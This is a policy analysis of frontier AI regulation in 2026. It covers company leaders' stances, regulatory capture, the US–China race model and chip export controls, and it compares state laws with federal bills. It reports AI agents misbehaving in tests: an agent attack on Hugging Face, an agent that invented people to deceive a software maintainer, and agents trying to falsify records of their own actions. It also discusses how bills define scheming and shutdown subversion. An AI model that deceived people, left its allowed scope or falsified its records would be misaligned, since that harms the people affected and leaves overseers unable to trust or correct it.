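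In February 2026 Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The seventh premise of the case for regulation predicts this, since the company most associated with caution decided that it could not keep an unconditional promise. The change is also a reason to put little weight on Anthropic's later promises. Amodei seems to agree. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

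### OpenAI's change of position

Altman has changed his mind more visibly than Amodei, and perhaps more often. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* promised to "operate as if these risks are existential". That May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international inspectorate modelled on the one for nuclear energy, and suggested that governments or companies might agree to limit how much frontier AI could improve each year. Yet Altman criticised that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause, saying it missed most of the technical detail.

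In late July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI still opposed direct government regulation of models at that point and wanted independent industry bodies to check them instead.

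OpenAI reversed this policy about six weeks later. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI's growing role in AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and asked Congress to pass binding national rules before it adjourned in December. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* lists the main requests as testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and compulsory incident reports. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) adds evaluations that a model would have to pass before release. The headline of Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) fairly describes the change since July, but OpenAI was returning to something like its position in May 2023.

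OpenAI's proposal would let a company build superintelligence if it passed the required evaluations, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would make building it a crime, however careful the company was. OpenAI also takes a conditional position on self-improvement without human involvement, which it says nobody should pursue "unless and until it can be done safely". The difference between a condition and a ban matters most to people who think that no available test could show that a superintelligence was safe, because they believe that requiring companies to pass tests would only delay it.

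OpenAI wanted the rules to depend on what a model can do and to cover only the few companies that build the most powerful models. It also said the rules should not restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. These requests would conflict if an open model became as capable as the best closed ones. A capability-based rule ought to cover such a model, particularly because its developer could not recall it after release.

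On 14 September Altman added that companies needn't wait for a law. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe enough, before runs it expects to make a model much more capable. Later that month Altman told the UN Security Council that developers shouldn't train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

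On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and that the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor a model.

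Perplexity is at least a number, and OpenAI has offered to publish its own figures. Like a compute threshold, it may track how capable a model is overall, but it doesn't show whether the model would hide something from its overseers. The figures are also hard to compare unless every company measures perplexity in the same way on the same text.

OpenAI paused the training of an experimental model after the Hugging Face attack, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. The company says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it had to decide on it without knowing whether rivals were following comparable standards. Both pauses were temporary. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose release had looked uncertain, came out in mid-November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

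### Musk, Hassabis and Meta

Among the company leaders, Musk's actions differ most from his words. He signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and told Fox News the same year that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI has since raised $20 billion in a single round to speed up its work. When Musk backed Amodei in September, he proposed no policy of his own.

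Hassabis signed the 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction a global priority. Google, which owns his company, has nevertheless shown little sign of slowing down, though Hassabis may not control its release schedule. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on Amodei's essay, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, a Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which Amodei gave as his first reason to slow down.

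Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced in a November post that superintelligence was arriving. In the same post, he wrote that he could hardly imagine people staying in control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or of a system a thousand times smarter than they are, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He also criticised colleagues for the "lazy" assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe.

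But Wang did not ask for any rule. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, noticed that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it slow down. Wang wanted the industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on that path.

He answered some of this the next day in a second post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He credits himself and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with delaying the company's Muse model for months and taking a lead on the White House accord. He adds that Zuckerberg has asked all AI companies to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving customers instead of to recursive self-improvement. This would slow the process that worries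 Wang, but it would also suit Meta, which makes its money from serving billions of users. Neither man has asked for a law requiring it.

### Huang and Andreessen

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most of these companies depend on, told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He objected particularly to the suggestion that AI is so frightening that only a few companies should build it. He did sign the voluntary White House accord. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who questioned him at a hearing in December 2026, expects him to keep claiming that the government should not impose meaningful rules on his business, but she is an opponent, so her account of his views is not neutral.

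The investor Marc Andreessen rejects the idea of an AI takeover. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argues that AI is not alive and has no goals, so it will not decide to kill anyone. He wants companies to be free to build it as fast as they can, as long as the government doesn't protect the large ones from competition. Consistent with these views, his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies and spends money on elections to oppose strict AI rules.

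Huang and Andreessen both have a financial interest in a fast-growing, lightly regulated industry. That doesn't make them wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he owns shares in Anthropic should treat their reassurances the same way.

### Are the warnings marketing or regulatory capture?

Andreessen's essay also clearly describes the suspicion many people have about these warnings. He borrows an economist's distinction between two groups that supported Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported it because they sincerely thought alcohol was harmful, while bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. He thinks worried researchers are the Baptists of the AI debate, and chief executives who would profit from a protected market are the bootleggers.

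The suspicion covers two motives. A warning that a product might end civilisation can work as marketing, because it implies that the product is powerful. It can also help companies achieve regulatory capture, where regulation serves the companies it is meant to control. Critics close to the White House make this second accusation, NDTV reported in September.

Marketing explains vague warnings better than it explains costly measures. If the warnings were marketing, we would expect a company to make dramatic statements before it sells shares and fewer afterwards. Anthropic filed a draft for its share sale in June, and Amodei's first essay appeared in September, which fits. But he published his more demanding essay 11 days after the sale, and he was working on AI risks in 2016, long before he had a company to promote. Coxon's behavior is also hard to explain as marketing, since he attacked his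 employer and in November pledged to donate his equity. Some people suspected that his resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign, but accusing Anthropic of gambling with people's lives would be an odd way to attract investors.

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge, because a rule can be useful and still serve the companies that asked for it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply some of their duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cites both laws as examples of protecting small developers, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether the exemptions spare them the costs. The table compares what Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for with what they would be expected to ask for if the charge were true.

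| If the companies wanted protection from rivals, they would ask for | Evidence that fits | Evidence that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that small developers can't afford | Audits and risk reports cost less, relative to revenue, for large companies | Both want the new duties to fall only on frontier developers |
| Limits on open models, which undercut their prices | Anthropic wants a crackdown on large-scale copying of its models' abilities (Willison) | OpenAI wants open models left alone, and Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on them |
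| One weak federal law in place of state laws | OpenAI long opposed separate state rules (NDTV) | Amodei wants states to be free to go further than a federal law |
| Protection from lawsuits | Neither company's September proposals dwell on liability | Amodei says that compliance with a new law should not shield a company (Zvi) |

Amodei's requests in November are hard to explain as regulatory capture. A company seeking a monopoly would not usually ask for a regulator that could stop it from training its own models, or for 50 states to be free to add stricter rules. OpenAI's record fits that accusation better. In 2022 the company urged European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the EU's AI law, according to documents *Time* published in 2023, and in 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047.

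These examples suggest that OpenAI wanted less regulation, which is a different form of self-interest from regulatory capture. OpenAI praised regulation in general but in both cases resisted particular rules that would have applied to it, so its promises are worth checking against its position on each bill.

One such check came in September, when OpenAI endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against. They dealt with independent evaluation, audits, AI-enabled biological threats and chatbots for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bills on evaluation and audits the same day, so the endorsement can hardly have helped them pass. A better test would be whether OpenAI supports a strict federal bill while Congress could still reject it.

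After a Chinese company released the open model Kimi K3, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic foresight, said such models could undermine the leading companies' business, according to Inc. Russia, which cites TechCrunch. Rules that slowed open models would therefore be worth a lot of money to OpenAI, whatever their effect on safety. That makes the exemption OpenAI asked for in September significant, and a later change to that request would be significant too.

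Altman and Amodei both acknowledge the problem of a few people controlling AI. Altman said in July that he was terrified that some people might use real fears about AI to argue that "only this small group of people can have it". Amodei told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few company leaders, including himself, making decisions about AI (Rogelberg 2026, *I’m deeply uncomfortable*). Both say that if nobody should trust them to regulate themselves, somebody else has to do it.

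Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks this moves the problem to the regulator. He complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could block it. He also expects the large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. An exemption for small companies only partly addresses this concern, because a startup would lose it just as it became a serious competitor. Amodei proposes that authorities follow clear procedures when they block a model, but he hasn't said who would appoint those authorities or how a company could appeal.

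## The argument that competition with China should come first

Amodei proposes slowing AI down, but he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian states, because otherwise Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). People who put competition first think the United States shouldn't give up any of its lead.

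### The case for keeping the lead

The country that leads in AI may gain military and economic power that no other country can match. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The Wall Street Journal opinion article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. The first country to have such systems could use them to improve its weapons, industry and next AI models, so a small lead might grow into a permanent one. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* adds that the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern AI, so on this view even someone who mainly wants good regulation should want a democracy to stay ahead.

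American rules would also slow American developers without binding Chinese ones. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it. A single slow licensing procedure could delay American developers by that long.

If careful developers slow down, they may only make it more likely that a careless rival builds the dangerous system. Supporters of regulation should take this claim most seriously, because it is based on their own fear that humanity might lose control of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) opposes racing, but it explains that advanced AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so the least cautious developer may get there first and decide the outcome for everyone.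 It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. Trump has said that winning the race would help address the risks.

Delay would also mean more deaths and slower growth, even if China had no AI companies. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Each month of delay would leave more families in that position.

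### Adding a rival to the decision rule

The original test compared the expected loss that a rule averts, *r* × *p* × *L*, with the rule's cost, *C*. That cost already includes delayed medicine and growth, but not the danger from a rival. The extended test is whether

r × p × L > C + q × d × L

where *q* is how much the rule raises the chance that the rival takes the lead, and *d* is how much likelier a catastrophe is if it does.

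In Illustration A, the rule prevented 41 million expected deaths and caused a million through delay. Suppose that a catastrophe is 4 percentage points more likely if China leads. If the rule raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 5 points, it causes about 16 million more expected deaths, but still prevents more than it causes. If it raises that chance by 15 points, it causes about 49 million more, which outweighs the deaths it prevents. The break-even point is an increase of about 12 points.

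A person who also fears Chinese domination would add a loss for that, though it is hard to express in deaths. But *q* would be negative if an American rule slowed Chinese companies more than American ones, and the rival term would then count in the rule's favour.

### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race in which every team takes risks even though none gains from a disaster. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety is the probability that the AI works, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

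A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his coauthors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

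Suppose two teams are racing with µ and enmity both at 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they choose the same safety level, *s*, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Each extra win is worth *s*, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But in the half of races it would have won anyway, it is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team as long as *s* is above 0.5. Both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

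With an enmity of 0.5, beating the rival matters half as much, and neither team gains by cutting safety. With five teams and an enmity of 1, each team wins only a fifth of the time, so cutting safety puts fewer wins at risk, and safety falls to 0.2. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
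|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger because teams can then tell when a gamble is worthwhile. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks to compensate. If every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.5, the chance would be 50%.

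However, full information is safer than private information at an enmity of 0.5. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one that took large risks.

The model supports part of the competition-first case, since a team with a bigger lead can be safer. But it assumes that the leader spends its whole lead on safety, because a wide victory is worth no more than a narrow one. A government that always wants a wider lead would behave differently. Greater hostility between the teams also makes disaster more likely, so treating the race as a fight for survival adds to the danger. The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or *e* for the United States and China.

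*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker. In its model, players who consider coming second unbearable will race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), written in response to Amodei's September essay, leaves more room for restraint. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to go, from a complete pause to full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, it is stable for both to race or for both to hold back, so the outcome depends largely on what each expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety makes holding back easier to sustain but never rules out a race.

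### How far ahead the United States is

By most measurements, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April and found it about eight months behind. DeepSeek estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

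Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that favored the United States.

Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by just 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). But a model can be far behind in development time and still score almost as well, because good models all get close to full marks on easy tests. In CAISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by only 6 points on a science test where both scored at least 90%, but by 33 points on a harder test of abstract reasoning.

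It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. NDTV reported that the British AISI put leading open Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. But CFR thought the gap might be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their own research. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models in July. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is therefore reasonable, though whether regulation would make the US lose that lead is a separate question.

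### Whether American rules would lose the lead

Chinese companies make some of their progress by following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They copy methods that American companies have already proven, buy training data after its price has fallen, and use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation closes about half of that gap.

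If this is right, an American slowdown would slow China too. If American companies tested each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing power or automated AI research. These estimates rest on little data, partly because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they copy.

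Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences against copying have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, China should fall further behind. But its progress would also depend less on American progress, so the United States would lose more of its lead for each month it slowed down.

Light audits should reduce the lead very little, because auditors can check a company's safety claims while it keeps training models. Disclosure and incident reporting should reduce it even less. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes would shorten it more. If China didn't slow down at all, one 90-day wait would use up about three months of a seven-month lead, and several would use up all of it. The competition-first objection is therefore weak against audits but much stronger against repeated waits or an open-ended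 pause.

Some people fear that China would pull ahead during a slowdown because it has more electricity and engineers. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, thinks neither advantage would matter much in the time available. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for computing. As for talent, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

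### What the lead is worth

A seven-month lead doesn't obviously bring lasting power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. A war also depends on factories, energy, minerals and allies. Rivals also often catch up quickly. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

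A short lead would matter most during recursive self-improvement, because the first company to automate its research might pull away before anyone could copy it. But fast self-improvement also leaves little time to catch mistakes, so rushing would be most dangerous then too.

Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Without that control, Americans would gain nothing from having built the system first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the race model likewise assumes a disaster would leave every team with nothing.

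The best reply is that American developers are more likely to control AI than Chinese ones, which is the claim behind *d*. Some evidence supports this. ChinaTalk says that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months. But the attack on Hugging Face involved an American company's agents. American companies may also disclose more of their failures, so counting public incidents can't show which country is more careful.

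Racing also makes the leader less careful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development gives researchers less time with models at each level of capability, so they understand less about safety by the time models become dangerous. In the decision rule, racing to avoid the rival term raises *p*, the risk from America's own systems.

A lead over China could give the United States time for more safety work, but only if somebody decides to use it that way. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that, in practice, policymakers seem to think a larger lead is always better. If no lead is ever large enough, the need to get ahead first becomes a permanent reason not to regulate.

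The lead also belongs to the country more than to any one company. A company that slowed down alone for seven months would lose to its American rivals long before China caught up. A law that binds every American developer is probably the most practical way to use the national lead for safety. This is the strongest answer to the argument that competition should come first, because it treats regulation as a way to use the lead and not only as a threat to it.

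### Whether both countries could check a slowdown

If China slowed down too, the danger of it pulling ahead would shrink or disappear, but each government would need to know that the other was keeping its word. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a certain capability are developed, within a country or internationally. Inspectors can't see how capable an AI is from outside a building, so they would have to check the things that produce that capability.

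Chips are the easiest of these to check, because they are physical objects and training a frontier model takes a great many of them, but even chips go missing. The *Los Angeles Times* article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that American authorities have accused the Singaporean company Megaspeed of helping to divert restricted Nvidia chips to China. It is harder to check what the chips are computing, whether a company has found a more efficient method, or what it uses a secret model for.

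Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could check some of this. But each government would have to let outsiders into its most valuable laboratories, and they might steal the technology. The race model also suggests that teams may take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and his coauthors still think that trust and agreements could let teams escape the equilibrium. Inspectors would also reveal less if they reported only whether a company had kept to the limits, not how capable its models were.

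Verification doesn't have to be perfect. If the United States is seven months ahead, it needs to catch cheating before China catches up, and then it can speed up again. China has no such margin, so it would need stronger guarantees or more trust. The closer the two countries get, the more reliable the inspections have to be for both. This is a reason to develop verification methods now, even if neither government is ready to sign an agreement.

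The United States and China aren't currently close to a treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his Chinese counterpart have discussed testing standards and an emergency channel, with few tangible results so far. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that Trump told a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Supporters of an American law can't wait for a treaty, so they have to show that the law would be worth having even if China never agreed to one.

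### Why both camps support chip export controls

Export controls limit the sale of advanced chips, and of the equipment that makes them, to China. People who want the United States to win the race support these controls because they slow China down. So do people who want to slow AI down, because the controls limit how many developers can reach the frontier and lengthen the lead that the United States could use to work on safety. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei calls for a slowdown and also supports these controls and stronger protection against model theft, both of which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

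AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that existing export controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Opponents often argue that the controls push China to develop its own chips sooner. AI Futures Project expects that relying on domestic chips would leave Chinese companies with even less computing power for their money. However, the controls could increase hostility, which makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and his coauthors' model.

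Nvidia has led the opposition. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. The Los Angeles Times adds that some of Trump's advisers were sceptical of commercial warfare with China, and that Trump didn't want to upset relations with Xi Jinping. Allowing these sales is hard to reconcile with the administration's argument that the race is too close to risk slowing American companies with regulation, since the sales would give China chips it lacks.

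The administration moved towards tighter controls on 16 November, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Bessent had pushed for action for months. In Congress, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

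## What American laws and bills would require

Export controls limit the chips that American companies can sell abroad, but no federal statute yet restricts the AI they can build at home on the grounds that people might lose control of it. The binding duties come from state laws. Bills in Congress cover most of the possible rules between disclosure and a permanent ban. They differ largely in their definitions, which determine whether a rule applies to a given model.

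### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

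Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model evading its developer's control is one of the ways this could happen. But a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither, so that clause would not have required OpenAI to report it.

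New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. California added two laws in September 2026, SB 813 on independent evaluation and AB 1405 on auditors. That month Governor Newsom also ordered faster implementation of a law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315.

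### The federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would bar the release of any covered system whose developer had not. The programme would study how likely each system is to escape control, deceive its operators or become a weapon for a foreign adversary. Systems would not have to pass the tests, so a company could release a model even after testers reported that it schemes against its operators.

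The programme would mainly prepare for a later law. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its text of 22 July divides developers by size, measured over the previous three years:

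- **Every frontier developer** would publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- **A large developer**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also register, publish a safety framework, report every three months on the risks from models it uses internally, and hire an outside auditor every year.
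- **A very large developer**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire an "independent verification organisation" that the Commerce Department has licensed.

The auditor would check whether a company keeps to its own framework, while the verification organisation would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. A company whose framework promised very little could therefore pass the audit and still be judged harshly by the verification organisation.

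The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical means to stop a system from running, cut off particular users or shut it down entirely. If a serious incident occurred, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use these means. Despite the bill's name, a person would have to decide to shut a system down.

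Senator Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House (H.R. 10538) the next day. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the bill would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning any system at or above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Companies also could not deploy unreleased systems during this pause. Afterwards, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and the ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

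| Instrument | Who is covered | How it treats loss of control | Main duties | Enforcer and penalty | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force |
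| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Seven alternatives, from ignoring instructions to subverting shutdown | Take part in federal tests; hand over code, data and weights on request | Energy Department runs the tests; at least $1 million a day | Not passed |
| H.R. 9925 (FRONTIER Act, July text) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Reportable, but undefined | Framework, incident reports, audits, independent assessments | Commerce Department and federal and state attorneys general; up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaching an emergency order | Not passed |
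| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu–Moran) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that cost over $100 million in computing | Pursuit of an unintended goal, outside structured testing | Keep the means to shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days | Homeland Security; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for breaching the emergency provisions | Not passed |
| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (Sanders–Casar) | Systems of at least 10^25 operations, and any superintelligence | Bans systems able to disempower humanity | Pause, then federal approval; permanent ban on superintelligence | New Department of AI; up to 20 years in prison | Not passed |

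### What counts as losing control

S. 2938 lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario", and a system has to fit only one to meet the definition. The first is behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 130 words when its operator asked for 100. The list also includes subverting a shutdown mechanism, which is much closer to what most people mean by losing control. The broad definition does little harm in this bill, because the government would use it only to collect data. In a law that allowed officials to shut systems down, the same definition would give them power over nearly every model on the market.

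The bill defines "scheming behavior" more narrowly, as deceiving a system's "human designers or operators". This definition fits most laboratory tests but excludes the clearest deception of 2026. In the British test, the agent that invented several people was trying to fool the maintainer of a public software project, who had neither designed nor operated the agent. The agent's behaviour would probably still count as a loss-of-control scenario, because it went beyond the scope its operators intended.

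The FRONTIER Act makes "loss of control" reportable without defining it. Unlike SB 53, it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. But the company's own lawyers would first have to decide, without a definition, whether the attack counted. The bill also makes a model's deception of its developer reportable if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in a test "designed to elicit such behavior". That exception is sensibly narrow. A hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, so a company couldn't use the exception to avoid reporting agents that tried to falsify records of their own actions during one.

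The AI Kill Switch Act has a much wider exception, which excludes any incident that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's breaches and the British case all began in structured tests, so the bill might miss the best-documented incidents of the year. Lieu and Moran could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an agent inside another company's servers has left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test would solve the problem.

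Sanders and Casar have narrowed their definition of superintelligence. Their summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. The press release for the bill's introduction, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. A system that only matched human performance would no longer qualify on that ground, but it could still qualify if it were able to destroy or disempower humanity, or to overthrow the federal government.

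### Two models and five sets of rules

Suppose one of the largest AI companies trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it. The company also has a more capable model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, which only its own staff use for AI research.

| Instrument | 3 × 10^25 operations, sold to the public | 2 × 10^26 operations, used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not covered | Covered by the framework, risk summaries and incident reports |
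| S. 2938 | Not covered | Developer must take part in tests, but the limit on release doesn't matter yet |
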